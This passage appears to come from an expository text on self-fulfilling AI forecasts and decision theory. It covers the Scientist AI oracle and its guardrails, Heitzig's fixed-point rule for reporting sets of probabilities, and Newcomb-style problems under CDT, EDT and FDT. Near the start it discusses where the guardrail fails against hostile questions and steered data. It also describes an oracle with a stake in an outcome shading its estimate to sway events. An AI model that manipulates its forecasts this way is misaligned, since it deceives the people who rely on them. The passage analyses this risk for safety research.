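A hazard that the posterior misses is harder to deal with, because the posterior's probabilities define which oracles count as dangerous. If the data contains no sign that a chemical is toxic, the posterior probability of harm may be low, the guardrail may let answers about the chemical through, and the oracle will count as safe under the theorem. The argument also does not cover hostile questions, data chosen to steer the posterior, several oracles interacting, or agents built on top of the oracle. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the system and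 that access would need to be restricted.

The authors describe part of their argument as informal. For example, they assume without proof that the network will come to understand statements as people intend them. The design also calls for training the oracle from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned from text without contextualisation. They think fine-tuning such a model could still provide useful evidence. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, in which it might forecast the effects of a proposed software patch while independent verification and operational controls provide other safeguards.

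### Publishing a set of probabilities

Even with an audited criterion, choosing among self-consistent answers also means choosing between outcomes in the world. If the scaffold tells the startup's founder 90% because success seems less harmful than failure, the criterion has helped cause her success. Heitzig wants to remove this choice by having the oracle report a set C of probabilities. Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the oracle announces C, and let f(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, be the chance if it gives no answer.

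Requiring only that f(C) lie in C would still leave the oracle to choose between answers. For the startup, {10%} and {90%} both meet this requirement and have no member in common, so there is no single smallest acceptable set. The uninformative answer "between 0% and 100%" always meets it too. The requirement also covers only the reaction to the whole set, but a reader told "10% to 90%" might decide to plan for 90%.

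Heitzig therefore uses the operator

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

which collects the chances that result from announcing each part of C, including the empty part. The oracle must report a set with F(C) = C. Every way of narrowing down such an answer leads to a chance that the answer already contains, and the answer contains nothing else.

Many sets may satisfy this equation, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them is contained in all the others. The theorem applies because the sets of probabilities, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice, and F preserves inclusion. If C is contained in D, every part of C is also a part of D, so F(C) is contained in F(D). The oracle reports the smallest set that satisfies the equation, called the least fixed point. This set is never empty, since it must contain f(∅), and if nobody reacts to the forecast, it contains only the ordinary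 probability.

Unlike the Brouwer argument for single forecasts, this one does not need f to be continuous. In the rescue example, suppose the firm also has a 90% chance of failing if nobody publishes anything. No single forecast is self-consistent, but the least fixed point can be built up from the empty set:

1. Giving no answer leads to a 90% chance of failure, so 90% enters the set.
2. Announcing 90% brings a rescue and leads to 10%, so 10% enters too.
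3. Announcing 10% alone leads back to 90%. Announcing both numbers leads to one or the other, depending on how the government reads the pair.

Nothing new appears after that, so the oracle reports {10%, 90%}.

For the firm without a rescue, the calculation takes infinitely many steps and follows the same sequence as repeated retraining, from 0.1 to 0.24 to 0.296 and on towards 1/3. Retraining required the firm's lenders to read every forecast, whereas here the oracle only works out what would happen if they did.

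The full calculation also needs the reaction to every combination, such as "10% or 24%", and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Heitzig simplifies matters by allowing only intervals. He proves that the answer then runs from the no-answer baseline to the self-consistent number that the sequence approaches, under two assumptions:

- The reaction to a single forecast is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. This is the monotonicity assumption.
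- Announcing a range never leads to a chance outside the range of reactions to its individual members.

If the firm's lenders satisfy both, the oracle reports [0.1, 1/3]. Rounding outwards to whole percentages at each step lets the calculation stop early, with a result of 10% to 34%. Heitzig shows that this rounding can only widen the result, so the oracle does not report a narrower range than the exact calculation supports.

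| Case | Chance if nobody publishes | Self-consistent numbers | Smallest interval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 10% | 33% | 10% to 33% |
| Rescued firm | 90% | None | 10% to 90% |
| Startup | 40% | 10%, 80%, 90% | 10% to 40% |

The startup's interval assumes that the founder and her investors also satisfy the second condition. They do not in Heitzig's own version, because ambiguity unsettles the founder. When he allows arbitrary sets in that version, the answer contains every value from 10% to about 26% and scattered points up to 40%, which would be hard to report.

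### Who still gets to choose

In the Scientist AI, the people who write the scaffold's criteria decide among self-consistent answers, but their criteria may not single one out. All three of the startup's numbers satisfy the consistency equation exactly, and a preference for less harm doesn't help if the designers never classified the startup's failure as a harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits the least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the founder hears 80%, the number that repeated retraining would drift away from.

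Heitzig's rule leaves the system no choice of answer, but the system's designers still have to choose a version of the rule. The smallest answer for the startup omits 80% and 90%, because the sequence starts at 40% and falls to 10%. He also defines an "even-handed" answer, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. In his example, this set runs from 10% to 90%. He leaves open which version is better.

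Even with the fixed rule, a small change in the oracle's estimate can also change its answer a lot. Suppose the startup's chance of success without an answer were close to 80%. The smallest interval would run from 81% to 90% if the oracle estimated that chance at 81%, but from 10% to 79% if it estimated 79%. An oracle with a stake in the startup could switch between these answers by shading its estimate by only two percentage points. So even when the oracle can't choose among answers, it still needs to be one that gains nothing from influencing the world, which is the purpose of consequence-invariant training.

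The two proposals can work together. Heitzig suggests having a network predict the reaction to each possible report and a separate search compute the set, with no training signal passing from the search back to the network. He offers his rule as a tie-break for the Scientist AI's scaffold, but notes that the scaffold publishes a single answer while his rule produces a set.

A set can also be less useful to the person who asked. A lender who would accept a risk of up to 25% should refuse a loan on a forecast of 33%, but a forecast of "10% to 33%" leaves the decision open. The interval is also wider than the lender's real uncertainty. Under the two assumptions, announcing any non-empty part of it leads to a risk between 24% and 33%. The 10% baseline applies only when no forecast is published, and the values between 10% and 24% are included only because the answer has to be an interval. The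 baseline cannot be left out, because the calculation would then start from the empty set and never leave it.

A range could be an advantage for a guardrail, however. Heitzig suggests using the upper end of an estimated range of harm to decide whether to publish an answer, withhold it or defer the decision.

Grading is also difficult because proper scoring rules do not extend easily to sets. Heitzig avoids this by scoring the network's predictions of individual reactions, each of which is an ordinary probability. But only the report the oracle publishes has an outcome to score against. He leaves open how to estimate reactions to the other reports, which is the same gap that Fornasiere and colleagues identify in the Scientist AI.

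## Newcomb's problem as a causal graph

In Newcomb's problem, you stand in front of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to one-box. You know all this, and that the predictor correctly forecasts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, but you don't know what it forecast for you.

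| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The philosopher Robert Nozick first published the problem in 1969, with an argument for each choice. The two arguments correspond to two decision theories, which differ in how they calculate the expected utility of an action a.

- Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the action: the sum over outcomes of P(outcome given a) × U(outcome).
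- Causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on it: the sum over outcomes of P(outcome given do(a)) × U(outcome).

Let utility be the number of dollars you receive. Under EDT, your choice is evidence about the forecast:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Under CDT, the probability m that the million is in the box is the same whichever action you take, because your choice comes too late to affect the contents. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × m, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so two-boxing is better whatever the value of m.

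EDT and CDT also conflict when the predictor is less accurate than this. CDT favours two-boxing at any accuracy, and Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

### The missing common cause

The simplest graph of the problem has only two arrows, one from the choice to the payoff and one from the forecast to the payoff. The payoff is a collider, so the choice and the forecast are independent until somebody learns the payoff. This independence contradicts the story. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability q regardless of what people choose, it is right about a share q of one-boxers and a share 1 − q of two-boxers. These shares add up to 100%, but in the story they add up to 198%.

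The graph leaves out the common cause introduced earlier, the agent's disposition. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* includes it in its graph of the problem. Suppose half of all participants are disposed to one-box, everyone acts on their disposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. Conditioning on one-boxing then makes the million 99% likely. Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow from the disposition, so the million stays 50% likely. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 under CDT and two-boxing $501,000.

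Cutting that arrow makes the choice independent of the forecast, as in the simplest graph. A two-boxer who draws that graph therefore isn't denying the predictor's record. Spohn (2012) explains in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theorists accept the correlation but hold that an agent shouldn't use it when calculating expected utilities.

### Whether deciding is an intervention

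Causal and evidential decision theorists may disagree only about what happens when somebody decides. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute comes down to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings it about. According to Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, they held that both camps share the same normative principles but disagree about whether deciding is an intervention, with causal decision theorists holding that it is. Hitchcock extended this proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016).

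The blog post on interventionist decision theory gives three reasons to doubt the proposal. One is that an intervention may not be available. In the example above, the disposition fully determines the choice, and the predictor errs only by misreading the disposition. Nothing in this model could separate the choice from the disposition, yet the agent still has a decision to make, as does a robot whose program determines its actions.

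The available interventions may also be the wrong ones. If random electrical fluctuations in people's muscles sometimes made them grab a box, the fluctuations would count as interventions in the technical sense, because they would break the link between disposition and action, but nobody would have chosen to grab the box.

The remaining difficulty, which the post credits to Stern, arises when the agent is unsure of the probabilities in the model. Suppose she thinks two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, she has a 90% chance of intervening and, independently, a 90% chance of a good outcome. Under the other, both chances are 10%. Before acting, she gives the good outcome a probability of 0.5. If she learns that she has intervened, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and the probability of the good outcome rises to

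0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Yet neither hypothesis gives the intervention any effect on the outcome, so she would be acting on a spurious correlation.

The post's remedy is an older formula from the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. The agent lists the possible causal situations K, weights them by her present beliefs, and conditions on the action only within each one:

EU(a) = sum over K of P(K) × [sum over outcomes of P(outcome given a and K) × U(outcome)].

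In Newcomb's problem, the situations K are "the million is there" and "the box is empty". Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each, so the argument for it doesn't need the claim that the agent intervenes. The disagreement with EDT is therefore about a normative question, whether an agent should let an action change the weights P(K) when calculating the action's value.

### The smoking lesion

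A standard argument for two-boxing uses the smoking lesion, decision theorists' name for the earlier example of a gene that causes both smoking and lung cancer. To match Newcomb's problem exactly, suppose that smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to you, and that staying free of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose also that 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get cancer. Conditioning on the choice gives an expected value of $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. Intervening on the choice makes smoking worth $1,000 more than abstaining.

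Most people side with CDT in the smoking lesion problem. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses it as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, and treats Newcomb's problem as far more disputed. If only the shape of the graph and the numbers mattered, anyone who would smoke should also take both boxes, so a one-boxer who would smoke has to point to a difference between the two problems that the graph's shape doesn't show.

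One possible difference is whose behaviour the statistics describe. In Sjölander's model, people who follow EDT or CDT act entirely on their theory and beliefs. He also assumes that the lesion doesn't affect anyone's theory or beliefs, though the model doesn't require this. If the assumption holds, the lesion can affect smoking only among people who follow neither theory, so someone who deliberately applies EDT should not treat the 99% figure as information about their own genes.

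In a related argument from 1982, the philosopher Ellery Eells claimed that a common cause can influence an action only through the agent's beliefs and desires. The agent knows these before acting, so the path is blocked and the action gives no further evidence about the cause. This would let an evidentialist endorse smoking. But Eells applied the same argument to Newcomb's problem and concluded that one should take both boxes. A one-boxer who wants to use the argument to defend smoking must therefore explain why the choice is still evidence about the prediction once the agent's beliefs and desires are known.

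The nature of the common cause may also matter. Spohn compares the case where a gene causes both smoking and cancer with an invented one where the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. In both cases, smoking and cancer have a common cause, and smoking does no harm. Spohn would smoke in the gene case, but he thinks a rational person in the second case would neither smoke nor want to, because the common cause is part of the agent's own deciding. Whether Newcomb's problem is more like the first case or the second depends on what the predictor examined.

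### Spohn's case for one-boxing

Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. He still accepts CDT, but he now thinks it supports one-boxing once the graph distinguishes the decision from the action. He uses "decision" to mean the whole state of belief and desire that produces an intention.

Spohn develops the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money even if you don't drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't honestly form the intention. Spohn replies that the scientist asked for an early decision. A decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

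Applied to Newcomb's problem, the distinction gives four graphs. In all of them, the choice and the forecast determine the payoff.

| Graph | Link between choice and forecast | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Both boxes |
| Eells's | An earlier cause affects the forecast and the decision, and the decision causes the choice | Both boxes |
| Spohn's | The decision causes both the choice and the forecast | One box |
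| Spohn's, without the decision node | An arrow from the choice to the forecast | One box |

Suppose the forecast matches the decision 99% of the time because the decision causes it. Then do(decision = one box) is worth $990,000 and do(decision = both boxes) is worth $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but here they are ordinary causal effects. If the intervention were on the choice alone, with the decision already made, two-boxing would still be worth $1,000 more.

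Spohn calls the backward arrow in the last graph a "shadow arrow", a trace of the common cause he has removed. It doesn't mean that the choice changes the past. His usual rule draws the new arrow from the earlier effect of the common cause to the later one, here from the forecast to the choice. The agent's intervention would then delete it, and two-boxing would again be the better choice. Spohn therefore stipulates that such arrows always start at the action. He argues that whether a side effect of a decision comes before or after the action makes no difference to the causal structure, so the reduced graph should treat both cases alike. A two-boxer could answer that the timing does matter, since it determines what an agent can still influence when acting.

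A more basic objection is that Spohn's graph requires the decision to precede the forecast, but in the story you may first hear about the boxes when you are standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this. He thinks commitments can be like the many beliefs people have never thought about, such as that no polar bears live in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

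Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. In his own statement of the problem, participants get ample time, pen and paper after the predictor has filled the boxes. Suppose you arrive committed to one-boxing, the predictor detects this, and you then think the matter through again. This new deliberation can't have caused the forecast, and two-boxing now gains you $1,000. Spohn answers that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider. That explains how someone could get the million, but it doesn't give a person who is already reconsidering a causal reason to leave the $1,000. The objection is weaker against Spohn's account of the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision.

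Some causal decision theorists would also deny that Spohn's position still counts as causal decision theory. *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, for example, describes the requirement to take both boxes as reflecting a "core commitment" of the theory. Spohn's defence is that he gives weight to a correlation only when the agent's own decision is the common cause, and that every arrow in his full graph is an ordinary causal one. He would still advise a person with the smoking gene to smoke.

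### What a decision theory earns

Sjölander measures how much the thing that produces a choice also affects the forecast. His structural causal model of Newcomb's problem includes the agent's decision theory as a variable, D. Another variable, M, is the agent's subjective model of the situation, and G stands for everything else that the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. The choice A is 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing, and the forecast Y uses the same coding. With a separate noise term in each of the first five equations, the model is

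- G := f(noise)
- D := f(G, noise)
- M := f(G, D, noise)
- Y := f(G, D, noise)
- A := f(D, M, G, noise)
- U := xA + z(1 − Y)

where each f is a different function, x is $1,000 and z is $1,000,000.

Separating M from the rest of the model matters because an agent calculates with its own beliefs, which may be wrong. EDT and CDT agents both pick the action a with the highest expected utility according to M, but an EDT agent calculates that utility given A = a and a CDT agent calculates it given do(A = a). To compare the theories, Sjölander assumes that each agent's model is correct about the quantities its theory uses.

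The arrow from D to Y represents the possibility that the predictor picks up signs of how the agent reasons, for instance in eye movements or brain activity. Let A(d), Y(d) and U(d) be the choice, forecast and payoff that would result if somebody set the agent's theory to d. The comparison then takes four steps:

1. For any theory d, the expected payoff is E[U(d)] = x × P(A(d) = 1) + z × (1 − P(Y(d) = 1)).
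2. CDT agents always two-box, so they earn x + z × (1 − P(Y(CDT) = 1)).
3. EDT agents one-box if P(Y = 1 given A = 1) − P(Y = 1 given A = 0) exceeds x/z. For the 99% predictor this difference is 0.98 and x/z is 0.001, so they earn z × (1 − P(Y(EDT) = 1)).
4. Let Δ = P(Y(CDT) = 1) − P(Y(EDT) = 1). Subtracting the EDT payoff from the CDT payoff leaves x − zΔ.

CDT agents therefore earn more exactly when Δ < x/z, which is 0.001 here.

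| Effect of the theory on the forecast (Δ) | Average earnings of CDT agents minus those of EDT agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | +$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | −$9,000 |
| 0.98 | −$979,000 |

We can't infer Δ from the predictor's record. Suppose people's upbringing largely determines which theory they follow, and the predictor looks only at their upbringing. It could be very accurate, but teaching adults a different theory wouldn't change its forecasts, so Δ would be 0. If the predictor instead observed how people reason, the teaching would change its forecasts. Δ is the effect of intervening on the theory, while the 0.98 in step 3 comes from conditioning on the choice.

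Theories that tell agents to choose at random can do slightly better than theories that tell them always to one-box or always to two-box. Let x be the $1,000 in the transparent box and z the $1,000,000 that may be in the opaque one. If a theory makes agents two-box with probability p, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability q(p), the expected payoff is xp + z(1 − q(p)). For example, if q(p) = p², the best p is 0.0005, and the expected payoff is 25 cents higher than from always one-boxing.

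### Why a two-boxer may reject the measure

Sjölander's measure, E[U(d)], is the average payoff a population would receive if everyone in it followed decision theory d. He describes it from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could spread a theory through education or regulation. The measure lets him compare theories by a common standard, which he thinks much of the literature lacks.

In the smoking lesion, CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure, provided the agents' models are correct and their decision theory affects their welfare only through their actions. Under the same assumptions, no theory does better than Sjölander's "personal decision theory", in which agents maximise their own expected payoff under an intervention instead of the population's average. For example, if smoking is good for most people and bad for the rest, CDT agents all smoke, while personal decision theorists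 smoke only if it is good for them. Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption whenever the theory affects the forecast, because the theory then changes the payoff through the contents of the box. Personal decision theorists also take both boxes, and Sjölander assumes that theories recommending the same choice lead to the same forecasts, so they earn as much as CDT agents.

A two-boxer can accept all of this and still take both boxes. The policy-maker intervenes before the forecast and may change it, whereas the person in front of the boxes can intervene only on the choice, which comes after the forecast. Under CDT, the policy-maker should teach one-boxing when Δ is above 0.001, because the teaching causes the million to be there. It doesn't follow that one-boxing is rational for someone whose box the predictor has already filled. Similarly, a policy-maker might have good reason to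 teach a falsehood if a predictor paid everyone who believed it.

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers "why ain'cha rich?", and two-boxers have answered that the predictor rewards irrationality. Spohn once accepted that answer but now finds it self-pitying. Sjölander's threshold determines when the one-boxers' question is a strong objection at the level of whole populations. Functional decision theory and CDT disagree about whether an agent should evaluate its decision rule or its present action, and the threshold doesn't settle that disagreement.

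A one-boxer could also object to the measure. If Δ is 0 and everyone adopts EDT, everyone one-boxes but the forecasts don't change. A predictor that used to forecast two-boxing for half the population would now be wrong half the time. CDT's $1,000 advantage in the top row of the table therefore comes from a situation where the predictor may no longer be accurate.

### A predictor somebody could build

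Neal argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could run a real Newcomb problem today, because the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. Philosophers have often treated the predictor as fantasy.

His predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education, birthplace or brain volume, and relies on some categories having a higher share of one-boxers than others. In one example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and 20% belong to one in which 55% do. Forecasting the majority choice in each category would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of people in the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing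 is then $770,000 and that of two-boxing is $231,000.

The predictor first has to learn how often people in each category one-box when they believe the problem is real. Neal suggests running fake trials and bribing people to testify that the predictor was right about them. The accuracy the predictor claims may affect people's choices, and therefore how well it can predict them. If the trials show that it can't reach the claimed accuracy, the organisers have to try a lower figure. They are looking for a self-consistent accuracy, meaning one that the predictor can still achieve after announcing it. Neal thinks that a self-consistent accuracy above 50.05% very likely exists, but accepts that this is an empirical question.

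He also discusses a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They falsely told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, with high accuracy, and 65% took only one box. A simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate how well the rule would predict new people's choices, since the researchers chose it using the same 40 participants. The stakes were only about a dollar.

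The theories can agree even when the predictor is accurate. EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, so the theories conflict only if participants believe that the accuracy applies to them, whichever choice they make and given everything else they know. Neal gives the example of a philosophy student whose predictor asked her only what she studied. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Knowing her subject and how the predictor uses it blocks the fork between her choice and the forecast, so EDT also favours taking both boxes.

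If participants don't know their category, they should believe the advertised accuracy. If they know their category but not how its members tend to choose, their own choice is a small piece of evidence about people like them, and so about the forecast. Neal calculates what they should believe when the advertised accuracy is 70% and they start with no idea how common one-boxing is in either of two categories:

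- With categories of equal size, they should still believe 70%.
- With an 80–20 split, the figure is about 72% for people in the larger category and 63% for those in the smaller one.
- With equal categories and a further trait, unknown to the predictor, that divides people 80–20, it is about 56% for someone in the minority.

All of these figures are high enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Participants with different prior expectations about the categories can arrive at much lower figures, as low as 29% for a two-boxer in one of Neal's examples. Real people also know much about themselves that a predictor doesn't, so a predictor who wants to pose a genuine Newcomb problem might keep the categories secret.

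Neal thinks seeing how such a predictor works makes two-boxing the clear choice. Taking one box may tell you something about people in your category, but it doesn't put money in the box. An evidentialist could reply that this explains how the predictor works but doesn't show that good news of this kind is irrelevant to the choice. The concrete version still shows that the problem can't be dismissed as impossible.

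A 99% accurate predictor is harder to build by sorting people into categories. With two equal-sized categories, 99% of the people in one would have to be one-boxers and 99% of those in the other two-boxers. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating each participant's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation or the original.

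Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and you care only about the original's winnings. If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If you are the original, two-boxing gains $1,000. Weighting each gain by one half gives $500,000 for one-boxing and $500 for two-boxing, so CDT also supports one-boxing. The graph now has an ordinary causal arrow from the simulated choice to the forecast, and you might be the one making that choice.

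## Choosing a decision rule instead of an action

A graph of Newcomb's problem needs a node for whatever the predictor studied, such as the agent's disposition or its decision, to explain the predictor's record. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) supplies this node systematically. A mechanised causal graph is a causal Bayesian network in which every ordinary variable has one extra parent, its mechanism, whose value is the variable's whole probability table. The mechanism for a coin toss would be the coin's bias, and the mechanism for a decision is the agent's decision rule, or policy.

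Mechanisms can have arrows between them. In Newcomb's problem, let D be the choice, F the forecast and U the payoff. Let R be the agent's decision rule and M the mechanism behind the forecast. The graph has these arrows:

- R → D, because the rule determines the choice;
- R → M → F, because the way the predictor forecasts depends on the agent's rule;
- D → U ← F, because the choice and the forecast together determine the payoff.

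Unlike a causal influence diagram, this graph assigns probabilities to the decision itself. EDT needs them because it conditions on the decision, and it can't evaluate an action whose probability is zero. For example, an agent that is certain to take a $1 bill can't condition on taking the $100 bill next to it.

### Three calculations on one graph

In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best, given that every instance of the function would produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed it as a rival to both EDT and CDT. MacDermott and colleagues define it as an intervention on the decision rule. With O for whatever the agent observes before choosing, the three theories maximise

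- EDT: E[U given D = d, O = o]
- CDT: E[U given do(D = d), O = o]
- FDT: E[U given do(R = r)].

In the standard problem the agent learns nothing about the forecast, so the diagram does not need O. The choice then connects to the payoff through the direct arrow D → U and the path D ← R → M → F → U.

EDT recommends one box, because conditioning on D leaves both connections open. CDT recommends both boxes, because intervening on D deletes the arrow R → D and leaves only the direct connection. FDT recommends one box, because intervening on R affects the payoff through both the choice and the forecast. Its expected payoffs are the same as EDT's: $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

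Spohn reached these figures by intervening on the agent's decision, but he needed the decision to come before the forecast. A decision rule can exist before anyone has deliberated. A program, for example, has one before it first runs, and a predictor can read the code. If you reconsider while standing in front of the boxes, you are still following your rule, and a predictor who knows the rule has already accounted for that.

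FDT also gives one-boxers a reason to treat the smoking lesion differently from Newcomb's problem. No arrow leads from anyone's decision rule to cancer, so intervening on the rule leaves the risk unchanged, and FDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a test that a causal decision theorist can accept. Before the forecast, a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box because that would cause the million to be there, but it would refuse to bind itself not to smoke because that would not prevent cancer.

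### When the agent sees the forecast

In the Transparent Newcomb problem, you can see into both boxes before you choose. In the obvious formulation, the predictor puts in the million if it expects you to take one box. Suppose your rule is to take both boxes if the million is there and only one if it isn't. If the predictor forecasts that you will take one box, it puts in the million and you take both. If it forecasts that you will take both, it leaves the million out and you take one. No forecast can be right, just as no published risk was self-consistent for the firm that the government rescues at 50%.

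The corresponding fault in the graph is a cycle, which a Bayesian network can't contain. You see the forecast, so there is an arrow F → D, but an accurate forecast of your action has to depend on that action, which requires D → F as well. Your rule also contradicts the purely statistical claim that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, so the problem isn't specific to causal arrows.

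One response is to forbid agents from following such rules. MacDermott and colleagues, following earlier work, instead change what the predictor forecasts. The predictor now puts in the million if it expects you to take one box *on seeing that the million is there*. This forecast is about your rule, so the arrows run R → M → F → D and there is no cycle. If you follow the contrary rule, the predictor correctly expects you to take both boxes on seeing the million and leaves the box empty. You then take one box, but the forecast was still right because it was about what you would do if you saw the million. They conclude that, in general, accurate predictions should depend on an agent's decision rule and never on its decision.

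Now suppose you see the million. EDT conditions on this observation, which blocks the path from D through R and M to U, because F lies on it. Only the direct arrow is left, so EDT agrees with CDT that you should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

FDT doesn't condition on the observation, so the path R → M → F → U stays open. FDT compares the average payoffs of whole rules. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the four possible rules have the following average payoffs.

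| If the million is there | If it is not | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

An agent with the rule in the top row finds the million 99% of the time and otherwise takes the $1,000:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

EDT and CDT agents take both boxes whatever they see. They find the million only when the predictor makes a mistake:

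0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

To reach the top row, a CDT agent has to evaluate rules instead of actions and stop conditioning on what it sees. If it made only the first change, it would still condition on seeing the million, so it would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. If it made only the second, it would still intervene on its action, which can't affect the forecast, so it would also take both. MacDermott and colleagues use "updateless" for theories that make both changes. An updateless agent's rule takes the observation as an input, but the agent doesn't use the observation to choose the rule.

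The arrow from R to M represents ordinary physical causation, so an updateless version of CDT, which maximises E[U given do(R = r)] in a purely causal graph, also takes one box. The result therefore doesn't depend on FDT's unusual view of causation.

### The visible thousand dollars

Many philosophers count this verdict against FDT. You can see the million and nothing you do will make it disappear, yet under FDT you should leave $1,000 behind. Kocurek calls this "leaving money on the table" in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. MacAskill (2019) states the objection as a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, under which someone who is certain of the state of the world and of what each action will bring should choose the action with the highest payoff.

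In his example, you must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if it expected you to take Right. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. It wrote in a note that it expected you to take Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice won't affect how anyone treats you.

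FDT recommends Left. A rule of taking Left even in these circumstances saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in 10²⁴ cases, so it does better on average unless your life is worth more than $10²⁶ to you. MacAskill argues that a theory doesn't get people the most utility if it recommends burning to death to save $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection by appealing to prior commitment. If EDT and CDT agents knew in advance that they would face the Transparent Newcomb problem, they would commit to taking one box if they saw the million, which would raise their average payoff from $11,000 to $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if making this commitment is rational, predictably acting as if one had made it should be rational too. An agent that acts this way gets the same money without needing advance notice or a way to bind itself.

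They reinforce this with Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you promise to pay her $1,000 once you arrive. She can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. An EDT or CDT agent that reached the city would see no reason to pay. It knows this about itself, so it can't promise honestly, and the driver leaves it behind. Many people have the opposite intuition here and think a rational traveller would pay. The ride corresponds to the million and the fare to the visible $1,000, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who would pay the driver should also leave the $1,000 in its box.

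They have another argument, based on the value of information. For the single-decision agents discussed earlier, an extra observation could never lower the best achievable payoff, because the agent could ignore it. In the Transparent Newcomb problem, however, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If it saw the million, it would take both boxes, so the predictor foresees this and leaves the million out.

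A two-boxer can again reply that timing matters, because binding yourself before the forecast causes the million to be there, while leaving the $1,000 behind afterwards does not. Some causal decision theorists accept that an agent may rationally want to bind itself to an act that will be irrational when the time comes. MacAskill compares this with utilitarianism, where the standard for judging an act can differ from the procedure a person should use to decide.

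Yudkowsky and Soares think the two-boxer holds the strange position, because a two-boxer would have to hope that a beloved daughter never learns the correct theory of rationality. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise in which the agent leaves the $1,000 behind because it is doing something like cooperating with its past self. This gives the same recommendations as the updateless theories but treats the reason for them as separate from decision theory.

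The commitment argument is also weaker for someone who never had a chance to commit, as in the bomb case. Taking Left does better on average across many predicted agents, but the person looking at the bomb already knows which case they are in. Updateful and updateless theories differ on whether that knowledge should count, so neither the averages nor Guaranteed Payoffs can settle the choice without assuming an answer to that question.

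### Playing against a copy

So far, FDT and updateless CDT have agreed. They disagree in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent and an exact copy of it must each cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs for the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
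| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

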